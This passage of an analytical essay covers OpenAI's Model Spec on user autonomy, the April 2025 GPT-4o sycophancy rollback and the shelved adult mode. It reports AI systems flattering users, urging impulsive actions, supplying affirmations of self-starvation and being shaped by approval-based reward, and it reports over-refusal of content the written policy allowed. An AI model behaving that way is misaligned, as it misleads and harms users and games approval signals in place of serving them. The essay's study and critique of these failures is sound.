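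In 2025 OpenAI also separated what the model could say from what it could do. The model could act only within a scope agreed with the user, with no exceptions, even for an action that seemed to be in the user's best interest. So it could argue against the email, but it could not send the manager an apology afterward on its own initiative.

### What OpenAI presumed users to want

Under the October 2025 version, the model should assume, unless something suggests otherwise, that users have "a weak preference" for developing themselves, being kind, seeking the truth and seeing humanity as a whole flourish. OpenAI calls this an implicit bias for interpreting ambiguous instructions. If a user pastes in a rude message from their manager and asks for a reply, the model should favor a civil draft unless the user asks for a cutting one.

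Self-development, kindness and knowledge are typical entries on an objective list. OpenAI assumes that people want them but does not assert that they are good for people. Another assumption in OpenAI's list already says that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, which would cover truth and kindness if most people want them. By naming these aims separately, OpenAI seems to give them more weight than a generalization about what people want would. It may also have thought that "average, reasonable" was too vague to guide a model. The flourishing of humanity differs from the other items because it need not be part of the user's own good.

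In stating this presumption, OpenAI refers readers to a section headed "Highlight possible misalignments", meaning gaps between what a user asks for and that user's broader goals. OpenAI instructed the model to mention a significant gap briefly, respect the user's final decision and avoid arguing at length. The model was also to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking.

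As of October 2026, the model still follows the procedure in that section, raising a likely regret and then deferring. It is less certain that the heading or the presumption survives, and quoting the presumption as current would be a mistake. OpenAI seems to have moved away from it, since Mowshowitz lists kindness among the things removed and OpenAI now puts more weight on goals that users have stated themselves. But OpenAI also says that the five values do not limit the range of human values the model should respect, which leaves room for something like the old presumption.

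OpenAI also removed the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious". In August 2026, "Love humanity" was still under the heading "Use appropriate style", along with rules on text formatting and keeping spoken answers short. This helps explain why OpenAI could describe the removal as retiring style guidance. Both sections had user-level authority, and Mowshowitz would have preferred OpenAI to promote them.

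The loss may affect the manager who receives the email. A model trained to love humanity would have a reason to consider her whether or not the user would regret sending it. The new value of care partly replaces that reason, because it covers people who appear in the model's work as well as those who use the results. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast with the constitution that Anthropic, a rival company, wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action. If character guides a model better than rules do in unfamiliar situations, OpenAI's deletions will do the most harm where it has written no rule.

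### Human agency and a question about a breakup

The fourth of OpenAI's five values in the October 2026 version is "Facilitate human agency". "Agency" here covers both getting to decide and being good at deciding, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who has ChatGPT write every difficult message makes the decision each time, but may slowly lose the ability to write one alone.

OpenAI handles this by relying on what users say about themselves. If a request conflicts with a skill the user has said they want to acquire, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. For example, if a user has told ChatGPT that they want to get better at handling conflict, it should mention that they could draft the angry email themselves, with its help. It should simply write the email for a user who has shown no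 such interest. OpenAI thus appears to promote competence mainly where the user has asked for it, so promoting competence stays close to deferring to the user.

OpenAI took a different approach to a larger decision in its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It wrote that when a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI said new behavior for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

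The user with the angry email has already made a choice, and the model adds something to consider, while the user with the boyfriend wants ChatGPT to make the choice. OpenAI leaves this user in charge of the relationship by withholding the verdict they asked for. A friend might well answer "yes, leave him", and few people would accuse the friend of taking over. If OpenAI withholds the answer because it thinks users would rely on it too heavily, it resembles the friend in the earlier example who refuses to help with the shelves, and Shiffrin would call that paternalistic. A better defense is that ChatGPT has only one side's account of the relationship, perhaps written on a bad evening, and may have no sound basis for a verdict.

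Some evidence suggests that users, on reflection, would endorse the restraint. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people treat large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them or whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, they found that this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. They also analyzed 140,000 prompts that 52 participants donated from their chat histories. Participants were often unaware that they used chatbots this way, and expressed dissatisfaction after seeing the analysis.

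People seem to ask for something different from what they would want after learning the facts. The evidence is modest because 52 people is a small group, and an analysis that presents a habit as excessive reliance may itself cause some of the dissatisfaction. Cheng and colleagues also found that the habit has two causes, people's perceptions of AI and the models' behavior. If so, OpenAI can affect how often people hand over such decisions, and always giving verdicts would not be a neutral policy either.

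The August 2025 guidance is harder to reconcile with the October 2026 text when a user persists. Someone who has answered the questions, weighed the pros and cons and still wants an opinion has made their intent clear. Asking more questions would be hard to distinguish from the unwanted lecturing that OpenAI forbids.

### A harder email

Mowshowitz complains that the new examples avoid hard cases, which is true of two that KIberblick describes. In one, a model that automatically pays bills asks the user first when a payee's bank details have changed. In the other, a message to colleagues must not reveal that the user is pregnant. The angry email is an easy case too, because a warning takes seconds to read and the user can ignore it.

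OpenAI comes closer to a real conflict in an example about dessert. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it at once and flatly refusing as violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second gives it too much force. The model should instead ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding. That is sensible advice, but the stakes are low and the example ends before the user replies.

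Suppose instead that a user gives ChatGPT access to their email and writes in March, while calm, "When I fight with my brother, I'll ask you to send him something terrible. Don't send it, whatever I say. Keep it until morning." One night in June, after an argument about their mother's care, the user dictates a message that cuts the brother off for good. They add, "I remember what I told you in March. I've changed my mind. Send it now."

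Philosophers call an arrangement like the one in March a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Under OpenAI's text, the model may not quietly soften the message, pretend to have sent it, or refuse for good because it predicts regret. It also should not act as if the user had said nothing in March. The chain of command seems to favor sending. In the October 2025 version, a later instruction replaced a conflicting earlier one at the same level, and Mowshowitz finds the chain fundamentally unchanged. The rules on side effects also give the model little reason to hold back. In the new version, OpenAI requires explicit and specific permission before the model affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms, and the user has just given that permission.

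It remains unclear whether the model should send the message or wait until morning. The question that OpenAI recommends asking in the cake example does not help, because the user has already said that this is a deliberate exception. The rule against treating a prediction as a decision does not help either, since the user did make a decision in March about exactly this kind of night. Sending the message overrides that decision, and waiting until morning overrides the one made in June. Telling the model to leave the matter to the user does not settle which decision counts. Dworkin's definition is no easier to apply, because waiting would not be paternalistic if the user's consent from March still stood, but the user says that it does not.

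People have good reasons to want such a promise kept. The user set up the safeguard for a moment when they would feel sure of themselves, so it does almost no good if they can cancel it in that moment. Waiting eight hours is a minor inconvenience if it saves the relationship. GAMSTOP, Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, applies this principle by not letting people cancel before the period they chose has ended. Gamblers learn this rule when they sign up, but OpenAI's users get no comparable notice that a sentence typed in March could bind them in June. People also change their minds for good reasons, and the model cannot determine whether the argument that night revealed something about the brother that the user did not know in March.

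OpenAI could settle this by offering a lock that users knowingly switch on, or by stating that the model always follows the latest instruction once the user has confirmed it. Without either, a reader of the October 2026 text can expect the model to consider the March request, but cannot tell whether it will send the brother the message at midnight or at seven.

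## The flattering GPT-4o update: when approval was the target

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people so heavily. No user had asked for flattery, whereas the user with the angry email gives an instruction that they may later regret. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings of its answers, which favored agreement.

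Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate answers instead of improving the answers. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

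OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday it changed ChatGPT's system message in response to what it had seen, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

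### How approval entered the training

To make a chat model, OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on good answers written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe or in line with the Model Spec, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

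For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a user submits a weak short story. A frank critique gets 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a gushing answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 70 percent of the total, the critique scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. If its share drops to 60 percent, the gushing answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so a modest change in the weighting of the signals can alter the model's behavior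 everywhere.

The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account OpenAI published on 29 April, had simply attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

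Researchers and OpenAI already knew of the danger. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that reward models trained on people's preferences sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too. The Decoder covered OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which came two months before the update, under the headline *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic*.

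### Why the launch went ahead

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior generally produced good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

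OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. It judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results were favorable. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will usually do well on a test that counts them, so the test did not provide the independent check on the training signal that it should have.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for a while, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers from users were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

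OpenAI says that user feedback is critical but that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly. On this view, a thumbs-up is evidence about what a user wants, and it can mislead. Someone who believes that a good life consists in getting what one wants could accept that completely. OpenAI's explanation differs from a possible paternalist reading, in which the company now regrets trusting its users over its experts.

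OpenAI promised to treat personality and behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional early testing phase for interested users. It had given users little notice of this update, and promised to announce even subtle changes in the future.

### Approval, repeated use and endorsement

A user might paste the first chapters of a novel into ChatGPT and ask whether they are any good. If ChatGPT calls them extraordinary, the user might click thumbs-up and return every evening with another chapter. A year later, after forty agents have rejected the book, the same user might wish someone had pointed out the problems with its plot.

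"Giving users what they want" could mean optimizing for approval in the moment, which the thumbs button records, or for repeated use, which companies can see in logs of who returns and how often. It could also mean optimizing for what users endorse on reflection, which here would have favored a frank critique. A person may return nightly to an app they wish they used less, or be annoyed by an answer and grateful for it a month later. Companies can easily measure approval and use, but to measure endorsement they would have to ask people again after they had learned how things turned out.

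OpenAI trained the April model partly on approval, and return visits also counted in its favor. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version daily. OpenAI's own accounts support a narrower criticism than Mowshowitz's charge, reported by Semafor, that the company was "optimizing for engagement". They describe training on ratings and testing on ratings and usage, but do not describe any reward for keeping people in conversation.

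OpenAI responded to the broader charge in August 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes the company's statement that it is not trying to maximize the time people spend with ChatGPT and wants them to use it only when it helps. In the same August post, OpenAI said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show that, but not always, since the novelist also came back every evening.

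After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch flattery that people come to resent, such as praise for a book that then sells poorly, but not flattery they never recognize, because someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees with them.

### The rule on sycophancy and the rule on other objectives

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec had two relevant rules, at very different levels of authority. One, "Don't be sycophantic", is a user-level default. On factual questions, the substance of an answer should not change with the user's phrasing or stated opinion. The model may sympathize with a mistaken view but may not adopt it to please the user. When users ask for a critique, it should behave like "a firm sounding board" and offer constructive criticism.

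In OpenAI's example, a user shares a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. The good answer praises the haiku, suggests a sensory detail and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, which is fine in a modern haiku. An answer that only praises the poem counts as a violation. OpenAI also rules out harshness for its own sake. When a user shares a definition and says it feels "kind of bad", OpenAI counts both empty praise and unhelpful agreement as failures.

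A related rule on honesty forbids white lies. If a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, the model may not say that she surely will, but it can offer sympathy and ideas for rebuilding trust. Most people would forgive a friend for that white lie, so OpenAI holds the model to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold their friends to.

The root-level rule "No other objectives" forbids the model to pursue goals beyond those it gets through the chain of command, and lists revenue and upselling among the forbidden goals. If a user on the free plan says money is tight and asks about upgrading, the model should explain that the free plan may be enough. The list in the October 2025 text does not mention time on site, but OpenAI described the section in its March 2026 essay as a commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue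 or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

With that adjective, OpenAI promises to ignore only the time on site that does people no good. To tell that time from beneficial time, it needs a measure of benefit other than use. It therefore rejects the crudest version of the preference-satisfaction view, on which whatever people choose to do is good for them. It could still hold the informed version, which counts time as beneficial if the user would endorse it on reflection.

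Even a root-level rule would probably not have prevented the April update, because it governs the model's goals, while the flattery came from how OpenAI's staff weighted reward signals. The model could flatter people without aiming to raise usage. The promise in the March essay is more relevant because it concerns OpenAI's own intentions in training, though outsiders have little way to check it. Both wordings predate the October 2026 reorganization, in which OpenAI again warned against optimizing for immediate approval.

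### Whether users can tell what serves them

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues tested the effects of flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), and *Science* published a longer version in 2026. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

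They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, and the *Science* version reports three with 2,405. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to affirm them or not. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot were about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to use that chatbot again.

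So approval and repeated use both favored the flattering model, as they had in OpenAI's A/B test. It is harder to say whether that model served the participants worse, because the researchers measured intentions just after a conversation and did not follow people for months to see which relationships survived. Some of the harm also falls on the friend or partner who gets no apology. A person who feels vindicated and sleeps well may be better off by a hedonist's standards, but an objective-list theorist would still count the damaged friendship and the mistaken belief as bad for the user.

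Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and short conversations with the agreeable ones left them more extreme and more certain in their views. The researchers found that people enjoyed the validation, but that the one-sided selection of facts changed their views. If that holds generally, a chatbot could keep much of the warmth people like without misleading them through one-sided facts.

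In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that might disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations higher than others.

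Users who seemed to have acted against their values, or adopted a judgment that was not their own, rated those conversations below average. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated theirs highly. The evidence is observational, and an automated classifier identified the cases, but it suggests that later feedback, which OpenAI promised to weigh more heavily, would reveal some harms and miss people who remain deceived.

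The programmer Simon Willison quotes other Anthropic figures on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38 percent of the conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, and described both subjects as exceptions. A model can rarely check facts or get another person's account on these subjects, so the user's approval may be the only feedback available.

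If people prefer answers that serve them worse, a company cannot use their ratings as its measure of success, and a company that stops flattering may lose customers to one that doesn't. That doesn't by itself justify overriding what users ask for, and most of the case against the April update doesn't depend on paternalism. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister is asking for an assessment. Automatic reassurance ignores that request, which the rule against sycophancy requires the model to fulfill.

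### Choosing comfort knowingly

Some people want comfort and know it. For example, a best man might paste in his speech an hour before the wedding and write, "Too late to change anything. Just tell me it's great." He has a good reason, since criticism would only make him nervous. Adults choose flattering company and sentimental films, and nobody thinks they need protection. It would be odd to hold a chatbot's compliments to a stricter standard.

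Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, he can lift both the rule against sycophancy and the ban on white lies by asking explicitly, because both are user-level defaults. A user who only sounds fragile should get kindness and an honest answer. This division is sensible, because a model trained on approval ends up flattering everybody by guessing that they want comfort.

The experiments suggest that most people who receive flattery mistake it for an impartial opinion, so they have not knowingly chosen comfort over truth. Cheng and colleagues report that participants judged the sycophantic chatbot to be about as objective as the other one. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Feinberg's soft paternalist and a defender of informed preferences would both allow a company to correct that mistake.

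The best man can also see that praise he asked for is no evidence of how good his speech is. Users of the April model had no such warning and could mistake its praise for an honest assessment of their work. Many people would want praise only if it were sincere, and a model that praises them regardless doesn't give them what they want, however often they click thumbs-up.

The person who asked for affirmations about hunger made an explicit request, but OpenAI has stricter rules on encouraging self-harm, which users cannot lift. Developers can also override user-level defaults. A business could instruct OpenAI's models to praise every customer who uses its app, and the customers might never know. Users' autonomy does not justify this flattery, because the developer chose it. OpenAI promised in March 2026 that, in its own products, it would never use system messages to intentionally compromise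 the model's objectivity.

### Flattery after the rollback

Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 that the company's efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic had also lowered engagement. OpenAI then spent much of the second half of the year looking for ways to raise engagement without bringing the sycophancy back. That is compatible with its promises if people return because the answers have improved. But seeking more engagement gives the company a continuing reason to tolerate some flattery. Some users had also grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, which made it harder to take away.

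The work continued into late 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's notices, the company updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 29 October, the same day it published its reorganized Model Spec, to make answers more concise and reduce "overly flattering language". The update applied to users on the Free and low-cost Go plans and to people who were not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that ChatGPT can switch to once they reach their message limit. Their main GPT-6 model did not change.

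OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the difference between plans, and the main model may have needed less correction. The notice is also about language, which is easier to change than judgment. A model can stop calling a business idea brilliant and still agree that the user should quit their job to pursue it. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, it was the selection of facts that changed people's opinions, and a model can select facts one-sidedly in a sober tone.

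## Erotica for verified adults: the principle applied

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying subscribers. Altman responded with a post about attachment to AI models, where he wrote that OpenAI planned to "treat adult users like adults". In October he cited the same principle when he promised that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. OpenAI had still not released that feature by early December 2026.

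### What Altman said the principle meant

Altman described the most active role for OpenAI in his August post. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes him as writing that treating adults like adults would in some cases include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". He thought it was fairly clear how to handle a user who is losing touch with reality. He worried more about people who believe they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are being nudged away from their longer-term well-being "(however they define it)". He also thought it would be bad if someone wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to. *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* (Kellogg, 2025) transcribes the whole post, including Altman's caveat that this was not yet an official OpenAI position.

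Altman lets users define their own well-being, but does not assume they can tell whether they are achieving it. This is close to the informed version of the preference-satisfaction view. It also resembles the later guidance on the angry email, although a model cannot "ensure" anything if it raises a concern and then defers. A model that pushes back openly avoids the secrecy that OpenAI later warned against, but it still has to infer what the user really wants.

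*Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), published on OpenAI's website on 16 September, states the principle and does not mention pushing back. Altman wrote that "Treat our adult users like adults" was the company's internal phrase for extending freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom". For example, the model should not flirt much by default, but should if an adult asks. This sounds like Mill's harm principle, except that Altman's wording leaves open whether harm to the user counts.

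On 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, as Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reports. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems, but that with new tools the company could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". In December it would allow even more, "like erotica for verified adults". ChatGPT would also act like a friend for users who wanted one, though "not because we are usage-maxxing".

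After a day of criticism, Altman wrote a second post, most of which appears in Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI's Foray Into Smut*. In it he said, "we are not loosening any policies related to mental health". Read literally, that conflicts with his first post, which said OpenAI would loosen limits it had set for mental-health reasons.

Altman reconciled them later that month in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He said OpenAI had heavily restricted ChatGPT over the summer, partly to protect teenagers. Once it had age checks and some safeguards for users in distress, he said, it could give other adults their freedom back while still protecting people in a crisis.

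In the second October post, Altman also set a narrower limit than in the September statement, ruling out things that "cause harm to others". He added that OpenAI would treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently, and would try to help users reach their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". He told Cowen that the principle applied only to "adults of sound mind", a qualification that fits Feinberg's idea of soft paternalism.

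In August the principle gave OpenAI a reason to question what adults ask for, but by mid-October OpenAI was using it to justify supplying what they ask for. Haste may explain some of the difference. Altman told Cowen that he had written the erotica post quickly and closed his computer, expecting no controversy. The September statement is the best one to quote as company policy, because OpenAI published it and Altman evidently wrote it with care. But it needs the asterisk to explain why OpenAI treats an adult in a crisis differently.

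### A feature promised, delayed and shelved

OpenAI had been considering whether to allow erotica since the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the rule at the time, which prohibited the model from serving content unsuitable for a professional setting, such as erotica, extreme gore and slurs. OpenAI added a comment about possible changes. Around the same time, it told Mashable that it had no intention of creating AI-generated pornography, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

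The February 2025 version was looser. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the only sexual content it bans outright is content involving minors. The model may produce erotica in appropriate contexts, and it may also transform explicit material the user supplies, for example by translating a passage from a novel. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, users noticed a comment in which the company said it was exploring a "grown-up mode" that many users and developers had supported.

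OpenAI's written policy therefore allowed some erotica eight months before Altman's post. Users complained that the model refused anyway, including in a forum thread titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.* Someone there reported that ChatGPT had told them explicit content would never be allowed again. A chatbot's statements are poor evidence of its maker's plans, but the complaint illustrates how far a model's behavior can lag behind the Spec.

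OpenAI's planned feature was modest by the standards of the adult internet. It would cover text, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the result smut rather than pornography. OpenAI missed the December 2025 date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to work on things that mattered to more users. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, quotes the company as saying that month, "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults".

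On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI happened to publish its essay on the Model Spec, which defends user autonomy, the same day. The company confirmed the next day that it had shelved the feature, according to the Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). It said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

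Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian article from September, reported that the project had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotic content were still in force. No launch had been reported by early December. OpenAI reorganized the Spec between those dates, so the February 2025 rule on erotica can't be assumed to be current.

### The case for letting adults have it

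Adults in most democracies can legally read erotica, and bookshops sell plenty of it. Eric Hal Schwartz, in TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will 'be able to safely relax the restrictions'*, asks why a steamy story from a chatbot should be treated differently from a romance novel. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to film ratings, which keep some films from children and let adults choose.

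The tobacco example strengthens this argument. OpenAI wants its models to help a founder write a business plan for selling cigarettes, which kill people, without moral comment. A user who reads an explicit story about two invented adults harms nobody else, so moral disapproval can hardly justify withholding the story if it doesn't justify withholding the business plan.

OpenAI would only advise the tobacco company, though, whereas it would produce the erotica itself. Cowen suggested to Altman that OpenAI was merely saying it would not stop people, which understates what the company had offered to do. An adult's right to read erotica does not oblige any particular company to write it, just as a bookshop that doesn't stock erotica takes no freedom from its customers. On Shiffrin's account, the shop would still be paternalistic if its owner thought customers couldn't be trusted with such books.

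Privacy is another argument for the feature. In September Altman argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection given to conversations with doctors and lawyers. Sexual fantasies are among the most private things people type, and many would rather explore them with software than with a person. In *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content*, a proposal on OpenAI's forum, a user asks the company to permit "intimate role-playing for personal satisfaction" where it is private, safe and lawful. A setting would keep it away from anyone who did not want it.

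But to verify that users are adults, OpenAI must learn more about them than a shop learns from a customer who buys a paperback with cash. Altman accepted that OpenAI might ask for an identity document in some cases or countries, and called this a privacy compromise for adults. Under the forum proposal, a card payment would count as proof of age instead.

Adults who want sexual chatbots can also get them elsewhere. Elon Musk's company xAI offers a flirtatious animated companion called Ani. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms' share of a market OnlyFans used to dominate rose from 1.5 percent to 14.5 percent in a year. ChatGPT's refusals may protect OpenAI more than they protect users if they send people to services with weaker safeguards.

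### Objections about minors and other people

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents would keep their children off ChatGPT because they would not trust its age checks. At one point OpenAI's system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Engadget summarizes. OpenAI responded that the system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

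This objection is paternalistic toward teenagers, which Mill and nearly all other defenders of adult freedom accept, but not toward adults. Someone can believe that adults should have any erotica they like and still oppose the launch until OpenAI can keep teenagers out, so a better age check would answer the objection completely. Until then, adults go without a lawful product because of mistakes about other people's ages. Whether that is fair depends on how many mistakes there are and how much harm each one does.

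Other objections concern crime and people other than the user. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. The Next Web reports that when engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that staff were struggling to allow erotica while blocking child sexual abuse and non-consensual scenarios.

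OpenAI removed one serious danger by limiting the feature to text, which means it cannot make fake nude photographs of real people. xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of children and of real people who had not consented, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that this alarmed OpenAI's investors.

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, reportedly told colleagues that the company's defenses against child-exploitation content were too weak and that keeping teenagers away from adult material would be harder than executives believed. Frank Landymore wrote in Futurism that OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, for allegedly discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the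 concerns she had raised.

No public evidence settles which account is right. The reports of her opposition and dismissal come from the Journal, which relied partly on anonymous sources, and the timing is consistent with both accounts. Whichever is right, later reporting on the age checks and the filtering problems supported both of her warnings.

### Objections about the adult's own good

OpenAI announced an advisory council on well-being on 14 October 2025, the same day Altman promised erotica for verified adults. Its members, introduced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), include Munmun De Choudhury, who studies online technology and mental health at Georgia Tech, and David Mohr, who studies digital treatments for mental-health problems at Northwestern. Some of the council's first discussions covered what well-being consists of, a question Altman had left to each user in August.

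When OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it. They expected erotica to foster unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and minors to get around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead anyway. It was entitled to do so because it had said at the start that it remained responsible for its own decisions. Employees' concerns included compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and the loss of real romantic and social relationships.

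Apart from the point about minors, these objections are paternalistic, so Altman's remark about the moral police does not address them. The remark works against people who think erotica is wrong, but the advisers could see nothing wrong with erotica and still expect it to make some users lonelier.

The risk of suicide calls for the softest kind of paternalism, and Altman already allows for it by limiting the principle to adults of sound mind. That limit is hard to apply in practice because OpenAI can verify a user's age once, but a user who is well at that point may be in crisis months later, perhaps partly because of their attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT would have to detect the change during an intimate conversation with a user who may not want to reveal it.

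Compulsive use is a similar case when the user wants to stop. A man who has resolved three times to quit but still logs on every night is acting against his considered wish, which Altman counted as a failure in his August post. Helping him quit would serve what he wants, but his case would not justify refusing erotica to a woman who reads one story a week and is happy with the habit.

The worry about relationships is harder to reconcile with the principle. Suppose a sixty-year-old widower knows he could meet someone but, after thinking about it, prefers an erotic chatbot. An objective-list theorist may say he is missing something good regardless of what he prefers. A company that withheld the chatbot for that reason would be practicing hard paternalism, which Altman's statements of September and October seem to rule out. OpenAI's spokeswoman offered a milder response, in which ChatGPT would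 encourage users to seek relationships in the real world.

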